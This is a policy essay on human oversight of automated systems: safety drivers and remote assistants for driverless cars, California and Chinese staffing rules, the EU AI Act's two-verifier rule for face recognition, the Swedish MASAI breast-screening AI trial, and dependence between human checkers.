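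The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The investigators considered her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, usually because it seldom fails. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times in self-driving mode. Research cited by the NTSB found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. A safety driver's job therefore gets harder as the software fails less often, until the car no longer needs a safety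 driver.

### What the second operator added

The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator had reduced redundancy and given the remaining operator more work. She now occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The investigators thought a second person could have spotted a hazard and acted on it, and that having someone else in the car would have reminded the driver of her responsibilities.

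In Tempe, a second operator would probably have helped more by keeping the driver attentive than by watching the road. A second operator taking notes on a laptop might also have missed the pedestrian, but few people would watch television at work with a colleague in the next seat. Uber also encouraged operators to report one another's violations, which is difficult when everyone works alone. The cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. Operators worked both in pairs and alone during those months, so the total does not show whether phone use increased when they began working alone.

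Uber had also removed a technical safeguard, the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Leaving that system on might have protected the pedestrian at least as well as a second operator, without depending on anyone's attention.

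When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. The passenger-seat operator now had an explicit duty to monitor the road and the software as well as take notes, so the driver could concentrate on watching and taking over. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift.

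Uber also made technical changes, including leaving Volvo's emergency braking on, and tested only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 miles per hour. Because Uber changed so much at once and drove so little, no one could tell from its later safety record how much the second operator contributed.

The NTSB approved of restoring the second operator but did not recommend that any government require one. It asked Arizona to make developers apply for permission to test and to have experts evaluate each application. The application would have to include a plan for dealing with inattentive operators. This resembles analysis-based staffing, because a developer could propose one or two operators but would have to justify its safeguards.

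### How remote staff help a car

Companies that no longer put a safety driver in the car still employ people to help it remotely. Most are remote assistants, not remote drivers. Motional described how an assistant helps in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who investigated the industry in 2026. When a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends an assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. The software then checks whether the manoeuvre is safe at that moment and does not carry it out if something is in the way.

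Motional designs its cars to stop safely by themselves if the connection fails. If an assistant can't solve the problem remotely, the company may send someone to the car.

Waymo's remote assistants typically help a car for only seconds, then return to a pool and may next help a different car. Their tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A more senior team, based entirely in the United States, responds to collisions, talks to police and arranges towing. According to Waymo's letter, about half of its assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in the United States.

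Waymo reported about 70 assistants on duty and some 3,000 cars, or roughly one person for every 43 cars. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation pointed out that nobody outside the company knows how many of those cars are on the road at any one time. Waymo also reported more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, which is about 34 rides an hour for each assistant if 70 are on duty around the clock. Neither ratio measures how busy an assistant is, which depends on how often the cars request help and how long each response takes.

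As a last resort, Tesla's remote staff may also take control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, which can save waiting for someone to come and move it. Waymo says it does not use remote drivers, but it has built a tool for getting a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Whether that employee counts as an assistant or a driver could matter under a law that sets stricter requirements for remote drivers.

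Working conditions also vary between companies. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, assigns its remote assistants to 12-hour shifts (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, uses shifts of seven hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Remote assistants can become tired or distracted, so a legal minimum headcount would not ensure that they were equally alert at every company.

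### What the senator could not find out

Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies in February 2026. All seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). May Mobility said its figures were confidential and could mislead, because companies do not measure interventions in a standard way. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests for help was not material, since its cars resolve the vast majority before an assistant answers.

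Waymo's point about raw requests is fair, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's driving plan. That figure would exclude requests that the car resolved by itself. Motional disclosed only what its requests were about. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026. This suggests that the software got better at avoiding obstacles, but it doesn't show whether the total number of requests fell.

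Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Tesla told Markey where their remote staff worked but not how many there were. The seven companies also gave uneven answers about delays in communication between car and assistant:

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | None |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
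| Motional | Nevada | 300 milliseconds to the assistant, 80 back to the car |
| Nuro | United States | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Texas and California | None |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 milliseconds within the United States, 250 from the Philippines |
| Zoox | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst |

The senator's staff cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They found no equivalent threshold for remote assistance, where a short delay should matter less because the software is still driving. Tesla did not say how long its delay is, which is a significant gap because its remote staff can take control, although its low speed limit reduces the danger.

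Every company said its software would ignore unsafe advice. Markey's office doubted this because an NTSB investigation found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The office asked whether a slow connection or the assistant's lack of an American driving licence might have contributed, but did not show that either had. The incident shows that the car and the assistant are not fully independent checks on each other, since the car acted on the assistant's mistake, but one incident cannot establish how often assistants mislead cars.

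### When many cars stop together

During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times, and one hold for a dispatcher lasted 53 minutes. In response, the mayor contacted Waymo's chief executive and demanded that the cars leave the streets.

*Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, a later press release from Senator Dave Cortese's office, described the event as about 1,500 stalled vehicles. The Assembly transportation committee's figure of 1,593 counts stops, and one car can stop several times, so the number of cars was probably lower. Even if all of the roughly 70 assistants Waymo had on duty two months later had been available, there would have been about 23 stops per assistant. They would have had more time for each stop if the stops were spread over several hours than if most came at once.

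Both dispatchers and cars got too little help during the blackout, but even a single stranded car can be hard to move. In August 2025, a driverless car got stuck near a grass fire outside Redwood City, California, and nobody could redirect it. A highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it.

On 31 March 2026, about 100 driverless cars stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan. The authorities froze permits for driverless cars and later resumed granting them. Keeping a fleet from growing limits how many cars the next failure can strand, but it does not reduce the risk to cars already on the road.

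Extra remote staff help in a mass stoppage only if they can still communicate with the cars and the cars can still move. If the failure is in the communications link, or in software that every car needs in order to move, the company has to send people to the vehicles to clear the road.

### China's ratio

China had a ratio rule for remote staff before California considered one. The Ministry of Transport's trial guidelines of December 2023 allow fully automated taxis to run with no staff aboard in designated areas, if the city government agrees and safety is ensured. The guidelines require at least one remote safety worker for every three vehicles (in translation, the ratio "must not be lower than 1:3"), and a city could ask for more.

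A commentary on the website Human Progress attributes the ratio to both traffic safety and the political sensitivity of taxi drivers losing their jobs, and adds that the requirement "has since loosened". A commentary is weak evidence of what Chinese cities now enforce, so it is safer to cite the one-to-three figure as the national guideline's original standard than as current practice.

One person could plausibly watch three cars continuously, but Waymo's assistants do not watch cars between requests. A ratio of one person to three cars would therefore provide constant supervision at one company and a large reserve of idle staff at another. That reserve would help if a blackout stopped 100 cars at once, because each person would have three cars to deal with, compared with 43 at Waymo's overall ratio.

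### Thirty seconds to answer

California's first binding response to stalled cars was a 2024 law, AB 1777, which requires companies whose cars drive with nobody aboard to run a dedicated phone line for emergency services whenever those cars are on public roads. Since 1 July 2026, they have had to staff the line so that someone who knows the vehicle's situation answers within 30 seconds, compared with the 53 minutes the dispatcher spent on hold.

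Each car must also have a two-way voice link so a firefighter beside it can talk to the company. According to The Legal 500, emergency services can send an electronic message that closes off an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. This could reduce phone calls, because dispatchers would not have to ask for each car to move.

The law did not require a company to send anyone to the scene. Conklin (2026) explains in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that cities wanted this requirement because their emergency workers could otherwise be left to deal with a crash or blocked road.

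In April 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles gained more ways to enforce its rules. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, a penalty so severe that a regulator might hesitate to use it except after a major failure. It can now reduce the number of cars in an area, restrict the roads, weather or hours in which they operate, or require a test driver or support worker aboard under certain conditions. The company can ask the department to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem.

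Cutting a fleet raises the ratio of staff to cars just as hiring does, but much faster. The Federal Aviation Administration did something similar when it reduced arrivals at Washington after the 2025 collision. Requiring someone aboard would turn the driverless car back into a staffed one, but only at companies whose poor record had given the regulator a reason to intervene, not across the whole industry.

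### How SB 1246 lost its ratio

SB 1246, a 2026 California bill by State Senator Dave Cortese, at first required one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, a ratio like China's. By May it required one for every five "at all times", with a civil penalty of $5,000 for failing to maintain the ratio. A fleet of 3,000 cars would then need 600 people on duty, although California could have applied the requirement only to cars within the state.

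The May version would have required a company to clear an obstructing car within five minutes if the car could still drive, or within 30 minutes if it needed a technician or a tow truck. Remote assistants, remote drivers and technicians would all have needed to be in the United States and hold a California driving licence.

Staff of the Assembly's transportation committee advised legislators to remove the ratio, and it was no longer in the bill by the next committee hearing, on 1 July. The bill instead required companies to have staffing that let remote workers "immediately respond to all calls and incidents", according to the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026). The bill still defined "autonomous passenger service vehicle", the term the ratio had depended on, but didn't use it anywhere else.

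Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028. The official summary of the enacted text, which CalMatters publishes, lists these main duties:

- Companies must maintain communications capacity for "the maximum number of concurrent remote assistance or teleoperations sessions".
- They must use their "staffing and assignments" to ensure that technicians leave immediately after a crash or other incident, or when emergency services ask.
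- When a failure across the fleet may endanger traffic or delay emergency services, they must tell affected cities where the cars are and what state they are in. They must also send technicians, where appropriate, to cars they cannot recover remotely.
- If a commercial vehicle has no steering wheel or other manual controls, remote staff must be able to put it in neutral, move it as an emergency worker directs, or switch it off.

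The effect of the first duty depends on how a company calculates the maximum. A company that plans for the busiest hour of an ordinary week will be short of capacity in the next blackout, while one that assumes every car could request help at once will need far more capacity than it normally uses. Communications capacity also doesn't guarantee enough staff. A network might support 500 simultaneous sessions when only 70 people are available to conduct them.

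In the summary, the phrase "staffing and assignments" applies to technicians, not remote assistants. A company could therefore have too few remote staff and still comply with the duties the summary lists, as long as someone answers the emergency line in time and technicians set out promptly. The technicians have no fixed deadline for arriving. The department must adopt guidelines on reasonable response times by July 2028, whereas the May version called for regulations with maximum times.

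The law also leaves much of Markey's question unanswered. The May version would have required companies to report monthly how often remote staff or technicians had to take control, along with records of how many staff they assigned. The data listed in the summary of the signed law include technicians' response times and how companies handled emergencies, crashes and stalled cars, but not how often remote assistants intervene. Without that number, neither the regulator nor the public can easily judge whether a company has enough remote assistants.

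### The arguments over the ratio

SEIU, the union that sponsored the bill, relied heavily on the San Francisco blackout, arguing that it showed existing operations and rules were inadequate for the number of cars already on the road. The union also wanted the new remote jobs to stay in the United States because the cars were replacing American drivers. This argument concerns employment and doesn't show that an assistant in Arizona is safer than one in Manila. The July version of the bill also required technicians to work for the manufacturer or for a contractor that employed at least 50 of them. Committee staff called this threshold "seemingly arbitrary" as a safety measure, though they thought it might create jobs.

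The industry's trade association said that no other American state had an equivalent and that the bill conflicted with duties about to take effect. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, written testimony from a free-market think tank, objected to "inflexible mandates with arbitrary criteria" and preferred performance-based rules. It also criticised the bill for treating remote assistants and remote drivers alike. The final law partly met that objection, since the location and licence requirements now cover only remote drivers.

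The transportation committee's staff agreed with much of the industry's case. They cited research by Bogg and Birrell, who favoured about five to seven vehicles per supervisor, but noted that the same research suggested people could safely handle more. They expected the cars to improve, which would make a ratio based on 2026 vehicles obsolete. They also considered the $5,000 penalty too burdensome for a new industry. They advised legislators to consider waiting to see how companies complied with the 30-second rule.

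The staff were right that a single ratio poorly suits assistants who respond only to requests for help, since cars in some fleets may need help far more often than those in others. But waiting for the results of the 30-second rule would not settle the matter, because prompt answers do not show that anyone moved the cars.

The ratio's strongest advantage was the spare capacity it would have created. If the whole fleet stopped at once, each remote worker would have five cars to sort out, compared with dozens under Waymo's current staffing. On most days, however, many of those workers would have little to do. A company could get some of the same protection by training other employees to help in an emergency, cutting the number of cars on the road when a storm is forecast, or improving how its software handles a dark traffic light, but none of these measures would count toward meeting a ratio.

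The July version of the bill came closer to addressing the real problem. It defined a fleet-wide emergency as any event that affected, or could affect, several vehicles using the same software, communications or navigation system, wherever they were, which is close to the engineering definition of a common-cause failure. Committee staff worried that this was too broad, because a fault in only a few cars would trigger a notification, and reports of minor incidents could overload dispatchers. The enacted duty to notify applies only when the failure may create a traffic hazard or impede emergency services, which should reduce that risk.

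A city attorney or county counsel can sue a company under the new law. When a car obstructs emergency services for more than 30 minutes, the local government can receive up to $10,000 per vehicle in penalties. If a blackout left 100 cars blocking emergency crews for that long, the total could reach $1 million. The penalties give companies a financial reason to prepare for mass failures even without a required headcount, but only for cars that block emergency work. The May version would also have penalised ordinary obstructions lasting more than five minutes.

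In July 2026 the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers. A bill in Congress would require a 24-hour emergency hotline and national performance standards, but The Legal 500 considered it unlikely to advance in the current session.

### A person in the truck

Two California bills, AB 316 in 2023 and AB 2286 in 2024, would have required at least one human safety operator to be physically aboard any autonomous vehicle of 10,001 pounds or more on public roads, whether it was being tested or carrying goods or passengers. Governor Newsom vetoed both. A narrower 2025 bill, AB 33, would have stopped vehicles without a human operator from delivering goods directly to homes and businesses. It was still on the Senate's inactive file in the summer of 2026.

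The regulator has since moved in the opposite direction, and its April 2026 rules allow autonomous vehicles over 10,001 pounds on California roads if the company has the necessary testing or deployment permit. A company with a driverless deployment permit could run a heavy truck with nobody aboard, while federal law normally requires two people on a freight train in the state.

Aurora's remote assistants can advise its trucks but cannot steer, brake or accelerate them. The company says that if an assistant does not respond to a request, the truck will carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. This fallback covers problems the truck has detected. A person in the cab might notice problems it missed, and could also talk to police or help move the truck after a breakdown.

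A person aboard a truck that almost never makes a mistake would find it difficult to notice one on a long freeway journey. The operator in the Tempe crash was present, had completed her training and had driven the route dozens of times. If legislators revive the truck bills and want the person aboard to catch software errors, they would need to regulate attention as well as presence, perhaps by requiring the driver-monitoring cameras and four-hour limit that Uber adopted after the crash.

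## Face recognition and breast screening: two people to check one result

Some rules require a second person to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, a separate job from operating or monitoring a machine. Under the European Union's AI Act, two people will have to confirm certain face recognition matches because the software may be wrong. European breast screening programmes commonly have two radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, examine each scan. A large Swedish trial, by contrast, used software to remove one of these two human checks.

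### What the AI Act requires of designers and users

The AI Act imposes heavy requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include face recognition and hiring software. Its provision on human oversight, *Article 14* (published by the European Commission), mainly concerns the company that designs the system. The design must let the people overseeing the system understand its limits, interpret its output, notice malfunctions, overrule it and stop it safely. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The designer can build these measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

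That organisation has its own duties under *Article 26*, also in the European Commission's text. Article 26(2) requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It sets no minimum number of people, and Article 26(3) leaves the organisation free to arrange its own staff. An employer could therefore assign one trained person to oversee one or more hiring systems, as long as that person had enough support.

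Experience in the underlying job may not be enough to qualify someone to check an AI system's results. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher interviewed by Andrews in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, gave the example of judges, who have extensive legal training. He knew of little research on how to help them judge AI advice better.

### The two-person rule for biometric matches

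Article 14(5) is the only part of Article 14 that sets a minimum number of people. It covers remote biometric identification, which identifies people by comparing their face, or another feature such as their gait, with a database, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. An organisation may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

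The rule would cover a stadium that compared spectators' faces with a list of banned fans, if the law allowed such a system. It would not cover a door that checks whether an employee is who they claim to be. The definition of biometric identification reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm a claimed identity.

Article 14(5) requires two people only when the organisation wants to act on a match, so the work grows with the number of matches. It is not strictly a minimum staffing rule, because nobody has to be on duty while the cameras scan the crowd.

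Suppose the stadium scans 50,000 spectators and the software wrongly matches one in 1,000, producing 50 false matches. If a verifier mistakenly confirms one false match in ten, a single verifier would confirm five. Two independent verifiers would both confirm one in 100, or about one false match every two events. Requiring both to confirm a match would also lose more of the correct ones. If each verifier wrongly rejects one correct match in ten, the share lost would rise from 10 per cent with one verifier to 19 per cent with two.

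In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, the legislators justify the rule by citing the "significant consequences" that an incorrect match can have for a person. The European Commission's *Recital 32*, which concerns police use of live face recognition, adds that inaccurate systems can produce biased results and discriminate. Wrongful arrest is an obvious example of a serious consequence, but Recital 73 does not mention arrests, and the police are among the users who may be exempt from the rule. Recital 73 also does not explain why the rule requires two people, the smallest number that allows the first verifier's decision to be checked.

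Recital 73 also makes the requirement easier to meet. The verifiers may come from different organisations, and one may be the system's operator. Logging each verification automatically could be enough. The operator who ran the search could therefore approve the match, and a contractor's employee could click "confirm" a moment later. The word "separately" suggests that the two should judge independently, but Article 14 does not specify whether the second may see the first's decision. The value of the second check could depend on this, so laboratory studies of paired checking are relevant.

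### The exception for police and border authorities

The two-person requirement does not apply to police work, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Without such a law, a police force would still need two verifiers. But Article 14 does not define "disproportionate", and a government does not have to show that one verifier makes few enough mistakes. The exception also covers some of the uses where a false match could do the most harm, since these authorities can detain or deport people.

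Other safeguards apply when police search recordings for a particular suspect. Under Article 26(10), they need approval, in advance or within 48 hours, from a judge or an authority whose decisions a court can review. They do not need approval to first identify a suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. They may not base a decision that harms someone's legal position on the match alone, and they must document each search in the case file. A judge can refuse an unjustified search, but approving a search does not involve checking whether the two faces belong to the same person.

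### The delay and who will enforce the rule

The two-person rule is not yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for biometric systems, with a grace period for certain existing systems. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14 or Article 26.

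National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale meet legal requirements, will enforce the rule in most cases. The amending regulation, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for some systems, including those within very large online platforms. The Office can act against an organisation using such a system only if the organisation and the system's provider belong to the same company. A stadium that bought face recognition software from a separate company would therefore answer to a national authority.

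Inspectors will be able to use the system's logs to count how many people verified each match. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the system to log who verified the match, the image that produced it and the database searched. The organisation must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The logs do not have to record how long each verifier looked at the images or whether one could see the other's answer, so they may not show whether two checks were independent.

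### Testing whether the check works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test human oversight. An auditor can use a checklist, asking whether staff have been trained or whether the system has a stop button. Alternatively, researchers can run an experiment, recording whether staff who oversee the system for a set period notice and correct its errors.

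Checklists take little effort, but an arrangement can pass one without reducing risk. Experiments measure performance directly, but they require specialists, and their results may not apply elsewhere or after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist and adding an experiment where it leaves doubt. They also warn that without testable standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

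The two-person rule is easier to test than most of Article 14 because the verifiers have a specific question to answer. An auditor could plant known false matches among the real ones and count how many both people confirm. To be 95 per cent confident that a pair approves fewer than one false match in 100, the auditor would need about 300 planted matches with no wrong approvals. The verifiers must also be unable to tell which cases are planted, or they may take more care with those.

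This kind of test fits the standard that Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which is how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so. A second verifier with ten seconds per match and no access to the original footage would be in that position.

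### Two radiologists for each scan

In breast screening, a second radiologist reads the scans mainly to find cancers that the first missed. European guidelines recommend this double reading, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias in the Radiological*. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that many programmes, including Germany's, require two independent radiologists. The radiologists can refer difficult scans to a consensus meeting, which decides whether to call the woman back for more tests.

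Double reading still misses cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data from the German programme showing that screening detected only about 70 per cent of cancers from 2011 to 2016. Having two radiologists read each scan also doubles the reading work in a speciality that is short of staff in many countries. Most scans show no cancer, so the second radiologist spends much of their time confirming that nothing is wrong.

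### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could identify the scans that need only one radiologist. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's design and the cancers it found. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to either AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading without AI. The analysis excluded 19 of them.

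The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's scans they would read, so that they could not choose between the two methods. Of the 16 radiologists who took part, 14 had more than five years' experience reading screening scans.

A commercial program called Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to study the scan before displaying the marks. For the riskiest 1 per cent or so, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

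The program gave 3,800 scans, or 7.2 per cent, a score of 10. It failed to analyse 342 others because of software faults, and those scans received ordinary double reading.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's main measure, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number in each group.

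| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

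AI-supported reading cut the number of readings by 44.2 per cent and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. The plausible range for the increase in cancers found was 9 to 51 per cent, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The result for interval cancers is less certain. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), a breast radiologist treats the reduction as clinically relevant. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly describes it as not statistically significant.

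The researchers set out to show only that AI-supported reading was not much worse. They decided in advance to accept it if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 per cent higher, and the upper limit of 18 per cent was just low enough. This is a statistical form of equivalence test, although it is more lenient than the "as safe or safer" standard for one-person freight trains. It is also feasible, because screening finds several cancers per 1,000 women and a trial of 100,000 therefore produces hundreds of cases to compare. Rail disasters are far too rare for a similar trial of train crews.

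Finding more cancers may not prevent more harm. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, while others might never have caused harm. It is reassuring that the two groups had equal numbers of the lowest-grade tumours confined to the milk ducts, but among invasive cancers the largest increase was in the lowest grade. Only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women develop advanced cancer or die of it.

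### What the trial shows about replacing a person

A radiologist read every scan in the trial. The software replaced only the second reading, and only for about 92 per cent of the women in the AI group. The trial is therefore good evidence for using this software with one radiologist, but not for using it alone.

Unlike in ordinary screening, most scans in the AI group had one reader instead of two, and the radiologists had help from the software. No group had one reader without AI, or two readers with AI on every scan. The trial therefore cannot show how many cancers a second radiologist would have found among the scans that scored 1 to 9. The software may have helped radiologists find the extra cancers, while other cancers may have been missed because there was no second reader.

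Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested replacing radiologists with AI more directly. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found about 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found about 2 per cent fewer, which was close enough to meet the study's standard. Two radiologists still held a consensus meeting to review the scans that the AI flagged. The study also found that two radiologists plus AI detected more cancers than two radiologists alone. A programme that wants to find as many cancers as possible might keep both radiologists, while MASAI's approach makes more sense where radiologists are scarce.

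In the Swedish trial, Hernström and colleagues also intended the software's scores to influence the radiologists, making them more alert to cancer in high-risk scans and less inclined to raise false alarms in low-risk ones. The trial tried to make use of people's tendency to rely on software, which the AI Act treats as a danger. This works as long as the scores are right. If the software gives a cancer a low score, the only person who reads the scan has already been falsely reassured.

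Radiologists often overruled the software's warnings. They recalled only 38.9 per cent of the women in the riskiest group, despite the instruction to recall unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. This does not show that they examined low-scoring scans as carefully as they would have without AI. The interval cancer figures offer some reassurance on that point because they include cancers missed in low-scoring scans.

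The radiologists' habits may also have changed during the trial. An earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women found about 20 per cent more cancers with AI, compared with 29 per cent for the whole trial. The researchers suggested that the radiologists were learning to use the software and perhaps trusting it more. More trust may have helped them find cancers but could do harm if a later version performed worse.

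Common-cause failure is also a concern, because every site that uses the same version of a program shares its weaknesses, whereas two radiologists have different ones. Screening detected fewer lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a scan, in the AI group (31 compared with 40). The difference could easily be due to chance, and an earlier study did not find that software gives these cancers lower scores, but programmes should keep checking for such patterns after each update.

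The trial also kept enough radiologists to double-read the scans that the software could not analyse. A programme that cut its reading staff by 44 per cent would struggle to double-read every scan if the software failed for a week. It would have to delay results or use single reading without AI, which the trial did not test.

Results from elsewhere are encouraging but come from studies without random assignment. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Denmark introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 scans while false positives fell. MASAI used one AI program and one make of scanner, in a country that recalls few women. A screening service with less experienced radiologists or different equipment should therefore measure its own results before dropping a reader. Many Swedish regions have begun introducing the method, according to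 Lund University.

### Why one rule adds a person and the other removes one

The second person has opposite roles in these two settings. Both verifiers must agree before an organisation acts on a face match, so the second can only stop an action. This protects people from false alarms but misses some correct matches. In double reading, either radiologist can raise a suspicion, so the second can also start an action. This catches more cancers but relies on the consensus meeting to limit false alarms. MASAI's finding that software can replace most second readings therefore does not show that software could replace the second verifier of a face match.

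Mistakes are also easier to discover in breast screening than in face recognition, because biopsies and cancer registries eventually reveal most of them. Stadium staff who wrongly turn someone away may never find out, and the person may have no way to prove it. Face recognition accuracy can also change with the camera, the lighting and the people in the crowd, so a good result at one site might not hold at another. It is therefore reasonable to require a second person without waiting for a trial.

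But Article 14(5) does not allow a company to use one verifier by showing that one performs as well as two. Even if a trial as large as MASAI showed that one verifier with better software made fewer mistakes than two people, the company would still need two unless legislators amended the Act. A national law could exempt a police force from the same requirement without a trial.

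## Whether a second person catches the first one's errors

If two checkers miss faults independently, the probability that both miss a fault is the product of their individual probabilities of missing it. Two people who each miss one fault in 100 would then let through one in 10,000. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, called such independence "most unusual" when one person checks another's work. They also thought complete dependence unlikely, and expected most pairs to fall somewhere in between.

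Their handbook, written for the NRC, divides that range into five levels, each with a formula for the probability that the second person misses a fault that the first missed. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) restates the formulas, in which N is the second person's miss rate when working independently. The table gives the results for two people who each miss one fault in 100.

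| Dependence | Probability that the second person also misses | Result for N = 0.01 | Probability that both miss | Of 100 faults the first person misses, the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 99 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 | 94 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 85 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 | about 50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |

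At low dependence, it is as if the second person copies the first person's result one time in 20 and checks afresh the other 19. At moderate dependence they copy it one time in seven, and at high dependence half the time. The second person's skill therefore matters less than one might expect. If training halved their miss rate from one in 100 to one in 200, the pair would miss only about 3 per cent fewer faults at moderate dependence. Reducing the dependence from moderate to low, with no change in either person's skill, would cut the pair's misses by about 60 per cent.

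Adding more checkers also helps less than it would if they worked independently. In its guidance on SPAR-H, a method adapted from the handbook, the NRC tells analysts to assume at least moderate dependence for a second person checking an operator's work, and at least high dependence for a third. Suppose an operator and three checkers would each miss one fault in 100 alone. With low dependence for the first checker and the minimum levels for the other two, all four would miss about one fault in 22,000, compared with one in 100 million if they were independent.

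The NRC also suggests never estimating the probability of a single human error at less than one in 100,000, because at one in a million an analyst would have to account for the chance of the operator dying of a heart attack.

The handbook's weights of one in 20, one in seven and one in two came from judgement. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years, but Yang and Park found no documented basis for them. They have begun to estimate dependence from an experiment in which students started up a simulated reactor, counting how often someone who failed one step also failed a later one. In eight example pairs of steps, dependence ranged from 20 to 100 per cent, compared with the handbook's 5 per cent for "low".

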